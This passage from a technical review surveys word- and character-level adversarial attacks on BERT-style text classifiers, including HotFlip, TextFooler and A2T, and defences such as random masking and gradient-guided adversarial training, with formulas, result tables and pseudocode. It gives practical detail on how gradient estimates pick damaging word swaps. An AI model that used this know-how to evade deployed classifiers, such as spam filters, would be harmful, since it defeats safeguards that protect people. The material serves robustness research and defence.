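The idea has since spread beyond classifiers. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) studies detectors for machine-generated text, and one of its baselines is a later method based on SAFER's that also handles insertions, deletions and reordering.

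### Training or averaging?

These methods may score well because training on random changes made the classifier more robust, or only because randomness at prediction time made its weaknesses harder to find. Against an undefended recurrent network on IMDB, PWWS left accuracy 54 points lower than random synonym swaps did. When the network was defended with Random Substitution Encoding, the difference was less than one point. This defence randomises both training and prediction, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

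Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence because they tried two ways of combining the copies. In a majority vote, each copy contributes only its predicted label. The alternative is to average the classifier's raw scores for each label over all the copies, which preserves small changes in confidence. Here is accuracy under TextFooler on AG News:

| Defence | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
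| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% |

SAFER with voting gains 73 points over undefended BERT, which scored 5.6%, but only about 20 of those points remain when the attacker can see averaged scores. TextFooler looks for words that lower the classifier's confidence. If nearly all the copies vote for the same label before and after a change, TextFooler detects no drop and has no signal to guide its next change. At 90% masking, the copies disagree more often, so voting hides less of the change in confidence, and the scores with voting and with averaging are close.

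Voting may still be useful in practice, since real attackers would face the same obstacle. But Zeng and colleagues warn that SAFER's robustness falls sharply against attacks that change more than one word at a time, and they recommend using averaged scores to judge whether a defence works.

Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, found a similar effect without voting. They trained a classifier on randomly masked texts and varied the number of masked copies it averaged at prediction time. With four masked words per copy, attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time when the classifier used one copy, 78.9% when it used five and 82.6% when it used 50. With one masked word per copy, the rate rose from 86.7% to 100%.

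Averaging over more copies did not help, although it should have if averaging made the classifier itself more robust. The extra copies removed noise from the predictions, so the attacker could see more clearly which changes worked. Moon and colleagues conclude that the robustness came largely from hiding this information from the attacker. Random Substitution Encoding also relies on a single random copy, so the same explanation may account for part of its score.

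*MaskPure* (2024) uses no adversarial training. It randomly masks parts of each incoming text and fills them in again before classification, and reports robustness that matches or exceeds that of other defences. A classifier can therefore score well against standard attacks without being trained on altered words.

To measure what training alone contributes, researchers must give the classifier each test text exactly as the attacker wrote it. Jia and colleagues tested random augmentation this way, as did Xu and colleagues. In the latter study, the random baseline for BERT modestly lowered SP-Attack's success rate on all four datasets. Random augmentation helped in both studies, but many attacks still succeeded.

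## How does a gradient choose which word to replace, and with what?

A random draw almost never picks a word like "Linux", but a defender can search for such words directly. In gradient-based augmentation, the defender estimates how probable the correct label would be after every possible one-word swap, then makes the swap with the lowest estimate, keeps the original label and trains on the altered sentence.

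### The first-order estimate

Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ of a sentence $x$. Replacing the word $x_i$ changes just one of the embeddings from which the classifier computes this probability. If that embedding moved by a very small amount $\delta$, the log of the probability would change almost in a straight line, at the slope given by the gradient:

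$$\text{change in } \log f(y \mid x) \approx \langle \nabla_{e_{x_i}} \log f(y \mid x),\, \delta \rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Putting the word $w$ in place of $x_i$ moves the embedding from $e_{x_i}$ to $e_w$, so $\delta = e_w - e_{x_i}$. Adding the starting value gives an estimate for the altered sentence:

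$$v_w^{(i)} = \langle \nabla_{e_{x_i}} \log f(y \mid x),\, e_w - e_{x_i} \rangle + \log f(y \mid x).$$

Xu and colleagues use this formula in SP-Defense, a scheme that mixes gradient-based augmentation with other kinds. They compute $v$ for every position and every word in the vocabulary, then apply the swap with the lowest value. Because the loss is $-\log f(y \mid x)$, this swap also has the highest estimated loss. The method takes little compute and approximates the maximum in the worst-case objective over one-word changes.

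Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, whose natural log is −0.105. The gradient at the word is (−0.8, 0.3), and the word's current embedding is (0.5, 0.1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference | Inner product | $v$ | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.105 | 0.90 |
| Word A | (2.0, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.6) | −1.38 | −1.485 | 0.23 |
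| Word B | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.225 | 1.25 |

The defender would choose word A. The estimate for word B implies a probability above 1, which is impossible. This can happen because the estimate follows a straight line, which can rise past 0, the maximum for the log of a probability. The values of $v$ are therefore useful for ranking candidates, but not as probabilities.

The ranking can be right even when the estimated values are far off. Suppose this classifier has only two labels, and the log-odds of the correct one are an exactly linear function of the embedding. At a probability of 0.9, the log-probability rises by 0.1 for each unit of log-odds, so the gradient above implies weights of (−8, 3). The true probability of the correct label would then be about 0.00001 with word A and 0.996 with word B. Both estimates are far from these values but put the words in the correct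 order. In a real network, the log-odds are not linear in the embeddings, so the order can be wrong too.

### HotFlip

The estimate goes back to an attack on classifiers that read text one character at a time, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) presented in *HotFlip*. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for that character and a 0 in every other slot. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ subtracts 1 from one slot and adds 1 to another, so the estimated rise in the loss $J$ is the difference between two slopes:

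$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

This is the same calculation in another notation. A one-hot vector selects one row from the table of embeddings, so by the chain rule the slope for slot $b$ is $\langle \nabla_e J, e_b \rangle$. Subtracting the slope for slot $a$ gives $\langle \nabla_e J, e_b - e_a \rangle$. With $J = -\log f(y \mid x)$, this is the negative of the inner product involving $v$.

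Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about the Soweto township's 100th birthday. The classifier had labelled the original story World with 57% confidence, and it labelled the altered version Science and Technology with 95% confidence.

They also used HotFlip for defence. During training on AG News, they added altered copies of the texts to each batch, with 20% of the characters flipped. For comparison, they trained one classifier on character changes found without gradients, by random trial, and another on small worst-case shifts of the character embeddings. They then attacked all the classifiers with HotFlip:

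| Training | Error on unaltered stories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Shifted embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip changes slightly improved clean accuracy and reduced the attack success rate by 29 points, compared with less than 3 points for random changes. If the success rates count only stories that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, accuracy under attack rose from under 2% to about 28%.

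The attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to training against a weaker attack than the one used in testing. To save time in training, they computed one gradient per text and made all the flips at once. The test attack was strictly stronger because it computed a new gradient after each flip and kept several partly altered texts as candidates.

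This is good evidence that a gradient finds more useful training examples than random trial does, but the experiment changed characters, not whole words, and used the same method to generate the training examples and the test attacks. Misspellings are also unusually safe for augmentation, and safer than whole-word swaps, because readers can still recognise the intended words. People labelled the original stories with a median accuracy of 87.5% and the altered ones with 85.7%.

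The approximation is still used outside text classification. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score whole responses, to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. This takes one backward pass instead of a separate forward pass for each token.

### The cost of scoring every swap

A forward pass runs the classifier on a text, and a backward pass then computes the gradients. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position at once. After that, each candidate swap needs only an inner product. For a 43-word news story and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the methods compare as follows:

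| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every swap on the classifier | 1.3 million | 0 |
| Estimate from masked copies | 43 | 43 |
| Estimate from the original sentence | 1 | 1 |

BERT's base version has embeddings of 768 numbers, so computing the inner products for all 1.3 million swaps takes about a billion multiplications, fewer than a single forward pass requires.

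Xu and colleagues use the masked version to estimate κ and ρ, and the unmasked version for augmentation. Making one altered copy of each of the 120,000 training stories in AG News would take about 5.2 million forward passes and as many backward passes with the masked version, compared with 120,000 of each with the unmasked version.

Skipping the mask saves computation but makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. Any swap removes the old word and adds a new one. When a mask replaces the old word, the classifier's output already reflects the removal, so only the effect of the new word has to be estimated. The unmasked formula has to estimate both effects from a single slope. This difference probably matters a lot, since many flips seem to depend on removing a particular word. It may also explain why the masked version of Xu and colleagues' measurement algorithm beat the unmasked one.

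### Ranking positions and choosing replacements

Some attacks use only the size of the gradient at each word. Yoo and Qi, for example, add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries to decide which words to attack first, and find the replacements by other means. In the worked example above, this sum is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Ranking positions this way is fast because it avoids a separate forward pass for each word. When Yoo and Qi replaced TextFooler's usual ranking with the gradient ranking, the time needed to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

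The gradient's size measures how sensitive the classifier is to a small change in a word's embedding, but not whether the vocabulary contains a word in the harmful direction or how far away that word is. Suppose the sentence in the example has a second word, with a gradient of (−0.4, −0.1) and an embedding of (−2.0, 0). Its gradient size is 0.5, so a ranking by size would put it last. But replacing it with word A would move the embedding by (4.0, −0.5), for an inner product of −1.55. This is more negative than the −1.38 available at the first position, so a defender using $v$ would change the second word.

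Roth and colleagues prefer the inner product to cosine similarity because distance matters as well as direction, and cosine similarity compares only directions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested something similar in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, comparing two gradient attacks on a recurrent network for AG News, both limited to synonyms. The network's accuracy was 31.0% under the attack that chose replacements by inner product, and 61.5% under an older attack that matched only the signs of the gradient's entries.

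### Where the estimate goes wrong

A gradient describes only what happens near the current word's embedding, and the embeddings of other words are not close to it. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) note in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the error of a first-order estimate grows with the square of the distance moved. In the worked example, word A is about 1.6 units from the current embedding and word B about 0.4, so the error for word A could be about 14 times as large.

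Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate tends to favour words far from the original, because the inner product grows with distance. The estimate is least reliable for these distant words, so some will be chosen because of its error.

Lei and colleagues add that even synonyms can have distant embeddings, and that the ReLU units in many networks put sharp corners in the function. They therefore use the gradient's size only to choose which words to replace, and test the replacements on the real classifier. The objection about ReLU applies less to BERT, which uses a smooth relative of it.

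They also blame the linear assumption for the poor performance of earlier gradient attacks. Wang and colleagues got much better results, perhaps because they used the estimate more cautiously. They replaced one word with a synonym, computed a new gradient, and repeated this until the label changed. On the recurrent network for AG News, their attack reduced accuracy to 31.0%, almost as low as the 30.0% reached by PWWS, which tests synonyms on the classifier itself. Their attack took 29 seconds to produce 200 altered texts, while PWWS took nearly eight hours.

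As Roth and colleagues point out, the estimate for one word also assumes that all the other words stay fixed. Computing a new gradient helps with this assumption too. HotFlip's training examples broke it because they changed a fifth of the characters using one gradient. Augmentation that changes only one word doesn't have this problem.

Because the gradient's estimates can be wrong, a common approach is to use it to shortlist swaps and then test those on the classifier. Xu and colleagues do this when they estimate κ, but when they augment the training data, they apply the top-ranked swap without testing it. Some of these swaps presumably don't fool the classifier, so training on them may help less than the estimates suggest.

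The formula can exchange only one embedding for another, but modern tokenizers such as BERT's keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces, each with its own embedding. If the original word is one piece and the replacement is three, there is no single difference $e_w - e_{x_i}$ to put into the formula. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, give this as one reason gradient attacks are less effective on models that use such tokenizers. The software library TextAttack avoids the problem by restricting its gradient-based word swap to its own recurrent network, which treats each word as a unit.

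Ranking positions by gradient size is easier than choosing replacements, because it doesn't involve a new word. When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, Yoo and Qi rank the word by averaging over its pieces. A swap, however, might replace only one piece. If the tokenizer splits "unlikeable" into "un", "like" and "able", replacing only "like" might produce a string that no attacker would write.

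For the same reason, the method can't choose a word that is missing from the classifier's vocabulary. Attackers can, since many take their substitutes from separate synonym lists or embedding spaces. Xu and colleagues added special-word augmentation to SP-Defense to cover these words.

The formula does not require the replacement to be a synonym. For "good" in a favourable review, "bad" may well get one of the lowest values, because it makes the label "positive" less appropriate. To prevent such swaps when they adapted HotFlip to words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They also left very common function words alone. On a sentiment classifier, the attack then succeeded on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some of the swaps were sensible, such as "terrific" for "good" in an unfavourable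 review, but there were far too few for a training set, and they did not test word-level training.

Wang and colleagues were less strict and found many more. They allowed up to a quarter of the words in a text to change, and a replacement could be any word within a fixed distance of the original in an embedding space adjusted to keep synonyms close together. SP-Defense doesn't require synonyms, so its search can reach words like "Linux", but it can also produce sentences whose original labels are no longer correct.

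### Why the examples go stale

The gradient depends on the classifier's parameters, which change during training. Once the classifier has learned that "Linux" in a sports story doesn't make it a technology story, training on another copy with "Linux" in it helps little. A different word now has the lowest $v$, and a defender who generated all the examples at the start would never find it.

Ivgi and Berant measured how much this matters, using synonym attacks that query the classifier instead of computing gradients. In one arrangement, they attacked a trained BERT classifier once and then trained a new classifier on the original and altered texts. In the other, they attacked the current classifier at every training step, so that half of each batch consisted of fresh examples. They used two attacks: TextFooler, and a best-first search of their own that can return to options it had passed over.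 They then used both to test every classifier. These are the results on IMDB:

| Altered training texts | Accuracy under attack | Training time, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1 |
| 12 random copies of each review | 60.1% | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, generated once | 49.0% | 56 |
| TextFooler, generated at every step | 67.4% | 58 |
| Best-first search, generated once | 54.3% | 60 |
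| Best-first search, generated at every step | 78.9% | 271 |

The two TextFooler rows make the cleanest comparison because they use the same attack and almost the same training time, yet fresh examples add 18 points. Examples generated once did worse than random copies, which took a fifth of the training time. Clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 94% throughout.

On SST-2, fresh TextFooler examples added only half a point. Ivgi and Berant allowed so few synonyms that an average SST-2 sentence had about 28 permitted versions, compared with more than $10^{64}$ for an IMDB review. A fixed set of examples can therefore cover much of what an attacker might try on SST-2. Single-word augmentation from the full vocabulary is closer to the IMDB case, because it allows too many variants for a fixed set to cover.

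Wang and colleagues likewise argue that training needs many examples made from the current parameters. When they trained the recurrent network this way on AG News, its accuracy under their own attack rose from 31.0% to 83.0%, and its clean accuracy stayed at 92.6%. They didn't compare fresh examples with old ones, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from regenerating them.

The first-order estimate takes so little computation that Xu and colleagues can generate new examples for every batch. Each altered sentence needs one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass, about as much computation as training on one more sentence. Best-first search made training 271 times slower on IMDB because each example could take up to 1,000 forward passes.

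## Does gradient-guided training protect against attacks it has not seen?

Ebrahimi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each tested their classifiers with the attack they had used in training. Such tests overstate a defence's strength, because real attackers choose their own methods. Yoo and Qi gave their scheme, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), a harder test. They trained classifiers on examples from one synonym attack that needs little computation, then attacked them with four others. The protection carried over well on long film reviews but hardly at all on short texts.

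### Early attempts

Researchers were training classifiers on the outputs of attacks well before A2T, and the first results were discouraging. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a recurrent network with a genetic algorithm similar to Jia and colleagues' and succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews. They then made 1,000 altered reviews from the training set, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a new network from scratch. The new network labelled nearly all the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

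Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) got a similar result on IMDB in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*. Training on the genetic attack's examples lowered that attack's success rate only from 98.7% to 93.8%. It gave no protection against their own attack, MHA, which uses a language model to keep the altered text fluent. The success rate of MHA's black-box version rose slightly, from 98.7% to 99.6%.

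Other early studies were more positive, but they tested classifiers with the same attack that had supplied the training examples. Yoo and Qi call improvement under these conditions "hardly surprising". Li and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on the outputs of their BERT-Attack and found that the attack then became less effective. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) generated new examples in every epoch (one pass through the training data), and its attack's success rate gradually fell.

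### How A2T finds its examples

A2T is a cheaper relative of TextFooler. For each training text, it takes these steps:

1. Score each word by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the gradient of the loss $L$ at its embedding $e_i$: $I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert_1$.
2. Take the highest-scoring word and look up its 20 nearest neighbours in the kind of synonym-aware embedding space that TextFooler uses.
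3. Discard any neighbour that is a different part of speech, has a cosine similarity to the original word below 0.8, or brings the similarity of the whole text below 0.9.
4. Try the remaining neighbours on the classifier and keep the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word, up to a limit of 10% of the words or 200 queries.

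The code for TextAttack's *A2T* also does not replace very common function words. It never sets the limit on changed words below four, since 10% of a 20-word review would allow only two changes.

Unlike SP-Defense, A2T tests its substitutes on the classifier and adds an altered text to the training data only if that text fools the classifier at the time.

A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. Ranking words by gradient accounts for about three-quarters of the time saved. The rest probably comes from A2T's smaller sentence-similarity model, which needs a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder, and from trying 20 substitutes per word where TextFooler tries up to 50.

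Yoo and Qi trained each classifier normally for one epoch and then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, they attacked the current classifier to get a new set of examples, usually one for every five training texts. They didn't refresh the examples for every batch because the attack and the training would not fit together on one GPU.

### Results on seen and unseen attacks

The experiment covered BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, Yelp, MR and SNLI, with three random seeds for each. Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 random test texts at a time. Three of the unseen attacks were TextFooler, BAE and PWWS. The fourth was PSO, which moves a swarm of altered texts towards the most damaging ones and takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings. Here are the attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training:

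| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
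| **Average fall, four unseen attacks** | **19.2 points** | **4.5 points** | **3.1 points** | **2.5 points** |

Gradient-guided training does protect against TextFooler on IMDB, where accuracy under attack works out at about 32%, up from 14%. On MR it is about 8%, up from 7%. With 1,000 test texts, chance alone can move a success rate by a point or two, so the small fall in TextFooler's success rate on MR and the small rise on Yelp are both roughly no change.

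RoBERTa follows the same pattern, with average falls of 13.9 points on IMDB, 7.8 on Yelp, 3.4 on MR and 2.8 on SNLI.

Yoo and Qi emphasise that training lowered the success of unseen attacks in all but five cases (out of 64, counting both models and a variant of A2T). This fairly describes the direction of the results, but many of the reductions are too small to matter to anyone running a classifier.

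### Augmentation without an attack

Some of the benefit may come from training on more varied text. Yoo and Qi checked this with two kinds of augmentation that don't target the classifier's weaknesses. SSMBA hides random words and has a language model fill them in. Back-translation translates a text into German and back into English. Each method added about as many new texts as adversarial training did.

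They also trained classifiers with the variant, A2T-MLM, which replaces the synonym list with BERT's guesses for the hidden word. These are the success rates of both attacks against BERT after each kind of training:

| Attack and dataset | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | SSMBA | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, IMDB | 42.9% | 12.7% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| A2T, Yelp | 25.4% | 11.5% | 21.0% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
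| A2T, MR | 20.9% | 13.2% | 18.9% | 21.1% | 19.2% |
| A2T, SNLI | 53.3% | 15.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| A2T-MLM, IMDB | 76.6% | 61.7% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| A2T-MLM, Yelp | 47.1% | 42.5% | 27.9% | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| A2T-MLM, MR | 37.7% | 33.2% | 24.7% | 36.2% | 36.3% |
| A2T-MLM, SNLI | 77.9% | 76.7% | 37.1% | 76.9% | 77.3% |

On IMDB, SSMBA reduced the A2T attack's success rate nearly half as much as A2T training did, without using an attack to generate training examples. Against A2T-MLM it did slightly better than A2T training, presumably because SSMBA also gets its replacement words from a language model. On the other datasets, neither SSMBA nor back-translation made BERT much more robust. With RoBERTa, SSMBA raised the A2T attack's success rate on MR from 18.6% to 21.8%, but back-translation lowered A2T-MLM's success rate on Yelp from 53.2% to 43.8%.

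Yoo and Qi didn't run TextFooler, BAE, PWWS or PSO against the classifiers trained with SSMBA or back-translation. IMDB is the dataset where A2T protects best against those attacks and where untargeted augmentation helps most, so some of the 19-point average fall on IMDB may not depend on adversarial examples.

### Why replaying old examples is a weak test

Yoo and Qi also collected 1,000 altered texts per attack that had fooled the ordinary BERT classifier, and gave them to the A2T-trained one. It did very well on many of them. The table sets its results on stored TextFooler examples beside the share of fresh TextFooler attacks that failed:

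| Dataset | Stored examples labelled correctly after A2T training | Fresh attacks that failed, ordinary training | Fresh attacks that failed, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 15.0% | 34.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| MR | 57.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 2.5% | 7.8% |

On Yelp, a fresh TextFooler attack works as well after A2T training as it did before, even though the training seems to fix 87% of the errors. An attack searches for one classifier's weak points. Retraining moves those points, so most of the old examples stop working, but a new search can find others.

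Retraining a classifier with a new random seed is enough to change which adversarial texts fool it. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT classifier for IMDB with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 3.5%. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with a different seed and no defence. The new classifier correctly labelled about 76% of the texts stored from the first attack, but its accuracy was about 2% when they attacked it afresh. On SST-2, the same comparison gave about 45% on stored texts and 3% under fresh attack.

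The baseline for the 94% on IMDB should therefore be about 76%, not zero. Yoo and Qi also found that A2T training makes BERT's internal representations of original and altered texts more alike, but they measured this on the same stored examples, so some of the change may also come from retraining alone.

The seed result probably also explains why Alzantot and colleagues saw no gain in robustness from adversarial training. They generated their examples from one network and trained another from scratch. Many of the 1,000 reviews that had fooled the old network would probably not have fooled the new one even without adversarial training, so including them made little difference. A2T, by contrast, keeps training the same classifier, using examples that it misclassified at the start of the current epoch.

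Si and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples generated against an earlier classifier gives little protection against a fresh attack, even by the method that produced the examples. Adding TextFooler examples to BERT's training data raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 1.6% to 3.1% on IMDB and from 3.0% to 9.0% on SST-2. Their best result with this augmentation was for RoBERTa on AG News, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Stored examples can therefore sometimes help, but testing a classifier only on those examples can greatly overstate its protection against new attacks.

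### When protection carries over

The clearest pattern in the A2T results is that training protects better against unseen attacks when texts are longer. For both BERT and RoBERTa, the average fall in the success of unseen attacks is largest on IMDB, followed by Yelp, MR and SNLI, which is also their order from longest texts to shortest. The amount of training data can't explain this, because SNLI has by far the most, with 550,000 pairs, but the smallest fall.

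One plausible reason is that a long review, like a news story, usually contains several signs of its label. A classifier that learns to rely on all of them can tolerate a few bad substitutions, whichever attack produces them.

The limit on queries may also exaggerate the protection on long texts. Yoo and Qi allowed each unseen attack 5,000 queries per text. With 50 substitutes per word, TextFooler could need more than 10,000 queries to try them all on an average IMDB review, while a typical MR sentence stays well under the limit. PSO seems to run into this limit even against ordinary BERT, since it succeeds on 82% of MR sentences but only 44% of IMDB reviews. On both long-text datasets, its success rate falls furthest after A2T training. Some of the reviews that withstood attack may still be vulnerable to substitutions that take more than 5,000 queries to find.

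The source of the substitutes also matters. A2T and A2T-MLM rank words in the same way and share most of their filters, so comparing them nearly isolates this factor. On SNLI, A2T training cut the A2T attack's success rate by 38 points and A2T-MLM's by 1. A2T-MLM training cut A2T-MLM's success rate by 41 points and A2T's by 6. Training on synonyms evidently helps a classifier handle synonyms much more than other words that fit the context.

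Like A2T-MLM, BAE takes its substitutes from BERT, and A2T-MLM training protects against it better than A2T training on three of the four datasets. On SNLI, BAE's success rate against BERT fell to 60.9% after A2T-MLM training, compared with 75.9% after A2T training. But on Yelp, A2T-MLM training raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%. Some of the apparent protection against language-model substitutes may be spurious, because training on mislabelled examples can make a classifier insensitive to changes that alter the correct label.

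An attack with looser rules than A2T, such as TextFooler, can use substitutions that A2T never tries. Training on A2T's examples therefore does not cover most of the substitutions TextFooler can make. The A2T attack fools ordinary BERT on 21% of MR sentences, while TextFooler fools it on 92%. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports higher success rates for TextFooler against BERT classifiers on three other tasks, with 49% to 67% for TextFooler and 25% to 42% for A2T.

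A defender shouldn't want to block all of those options. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four substitution attacks on BERT and estimated that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the original meaning. Preserving meaning is a stricter test than keeping the same label, but Xu and colleagues' annotators found that the original label no longer fit nearly a third of TextFooler's MR sentences. A good classifier should change its answer on many of those sentences, which limits how far TextFooler's success rate on MR ought to fall.

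Later tests on short texts have also found small gains. *LimeAttack* (2023) tested A2T-trained BERT classifiers on MR, SST-2 and SNLI with five attacks that use the predicted label but not the probabilities. All 15 success rates were about 2 to 5 percentage points lower than without A2T, when they ranged from 23% to 29%. *TextGrad* (2022) tested a BERT classifier for SST-2 trained on adversarial examples from a more conventional scheme. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE succeeded against it 81% to 86% of the time, compared with 83% to 87% against ordinary BERT.

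Protection can carry over between quite different kinds of change, at least when the attacks are simple. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a BERT spam filter on messages with extra visible and invisible characters, then tested it on seven other manipulations. They conclude that protection transfers almost perfectly to similar character changes and poorly to homoglyphs, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. But ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the spam with similar character changes, so there was little left to gain. On homoglyphs, training on extra characters raised accuracy from 41.3% to 79.7%, compared with 99.5% when the training data included homoglyphs. That is a large transfer, but the test used stored messages rather than fresh attacks on the retrained filter.

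*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against HotFlip's word swaps did not reliably help against injected content, where the attacker adds text instead of swapping words. The paper covers models that rank search results or score responses.

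## How should training be divided between original and altered sentences?

A2T trains on about five original texts for every altered one, and SP-Defense roughly reverses that ratio. The training data must include some original text because the classifier still has to work on ordinary sentences, but the right amount isn't obvious.

### The SP-Defense recipe

Xu and colleagues start with a classifier that they have already trained on original text for 20,000 batches of 32 sentences. They then train it for another 20,000 batches:

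```
for each label y:
    build T(y), the list of special words for y

repeat 20,000 times:
    take 32 labelled sentences from the training set

    for 16 of them:
        use the current classifier's gradient to estimate v
            for every one-word swap
        make the swap with the lowest v

    for the other 16, choose at random between:
        - leaving the sentence unchanged
        - replacing a random word with a random word from V
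        - replacing a random word with a random word from T(y)

    train on all 32 sentences, each with its original label y
```

Here $V$ is the classifier's vocabulary, and $v$ is the estimated log-probability of the correct label after a swap.

Each of the 16 gradient-based sentences needs an extra forward and backward pass, so a batch should take about 1.5 times as much computation as one without them. In practice, training BERT on all four datasets took 5.0 hours in total, compared with 3.0 hours for random augmentation alone.

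### Special-word augmentation

Special-word augmentation covers words that $V$ lacks by taking its replacements from the training texts. For each label $y$, the list $T(y)$ holds the words that are much more frequent under some other label $y'$:

$$T(y) = \left\{ t \;:\; \max_{y' \neq y} \log \mathrm{freq}(t, y') - \log \mathrm{freq}(t, y) > 1 \right\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{freq}(t, y)$ is the frequency of the word $t$ in training texts labelled $y$. If the logarithm is natural, a word gets onto the list when it is more than about 2.7 times as frequent under the other label.

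Here are some invented counts for AG News, which has 30,000 training stories per label. The last two columns test each word for $T(\text{Sports})$:

| Word | World | Sports | Business | Science and Technology | Largest log ratio | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 4 | 2 | 120 | 900 | ln(900/2) = 6.1 | Yes |
| antispyware | 1 | 1 | 6 | 60 | ln(60/1) = 4.1 | Yes |
| launch | 480 | 200 | 450 | 520 | ln(520/200) = 0.96 | No |
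| season | 150 | 4,000 | 250 | 100 | ln(250/4,000) = −2.8 | No |

"The striker scored twice in the final" might become "The striker scored antispyware in the final" and keep the label Sports. If BERT's tokenizer splits "antispyware" into "anti", "spy" and "ware", the other two methods could not have produced this sentence, because each inserts only one entry from $V$.

The definition also admits words in $V$, such as "Linux". That could be useful, because seven of the ten words with the highest κ on AG News relate to technology, and such words probably belong on the lists for the other three labels. If SP-Defense makes about 107,000 random replacements and as many special-word replacements on AG News, random augmentation would put a given word from $V$ into a sports story about once. If $T(\text{Sports})$ held 5,000 words, special-word replacement would put each of them into a sports story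 about five more times.

However, the published definition sets no minimum count. A word that appears once in Business and never in Sports has an infinite log ratio, so it qualifies. Large collections of text contain many such words, so $T(y)$ could consist mostly of rare names and misspellings, and "Linux" would seldom come up.

Labels of unequal size could cause another problem if "frequency" means a raw count. If one label had three times as many texts as another, a word equally common in both would have a log ratio of ln 3, or about 1.1, and would count as special. AG News and MR don't have this problem because their labels are balanced.

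Special words are also riskier for sentiment than for topics. On MR, the list for positive reviews presumably includes words like "dull", which can make the label wrong, as "never" can.

Xu and colleagues tested how much a classifier relies on these words by taking training sentences that contained one of the ten words with the highest κ and deleting that word. Accuracy, which had been close to 100%, barely changed on AG News. It fell further on MR but stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. A topic classifier can therefore learn to discount "Linux" with little loss of accuracy, but a sentiment classifier sometimes needs "never" to classify a sentence correctly.

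The released code may use a narrower list than the published definition. *fibber.defense_strategies.sapd_strategy module*, a documentation page from MIT's Data to AI Lab, appears to describe this code, since Xu and colleagues call their scheme "SAP-Defense" in one table. The module has separate functions for gradient-based, random and "long word" changes. The function that finds long words takes the tokenizer as an input, so "long" probably means that the tokenizer splits the word into several pieces. The list would then include "antispyware" but leave out every word already in $V$.

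The gradient function also accepts a language model as an input, although the published formula does not use one. The language model could help keep the altered sentences fluent, but the documentation does not explain its purpose.

### How much of the training text is original?

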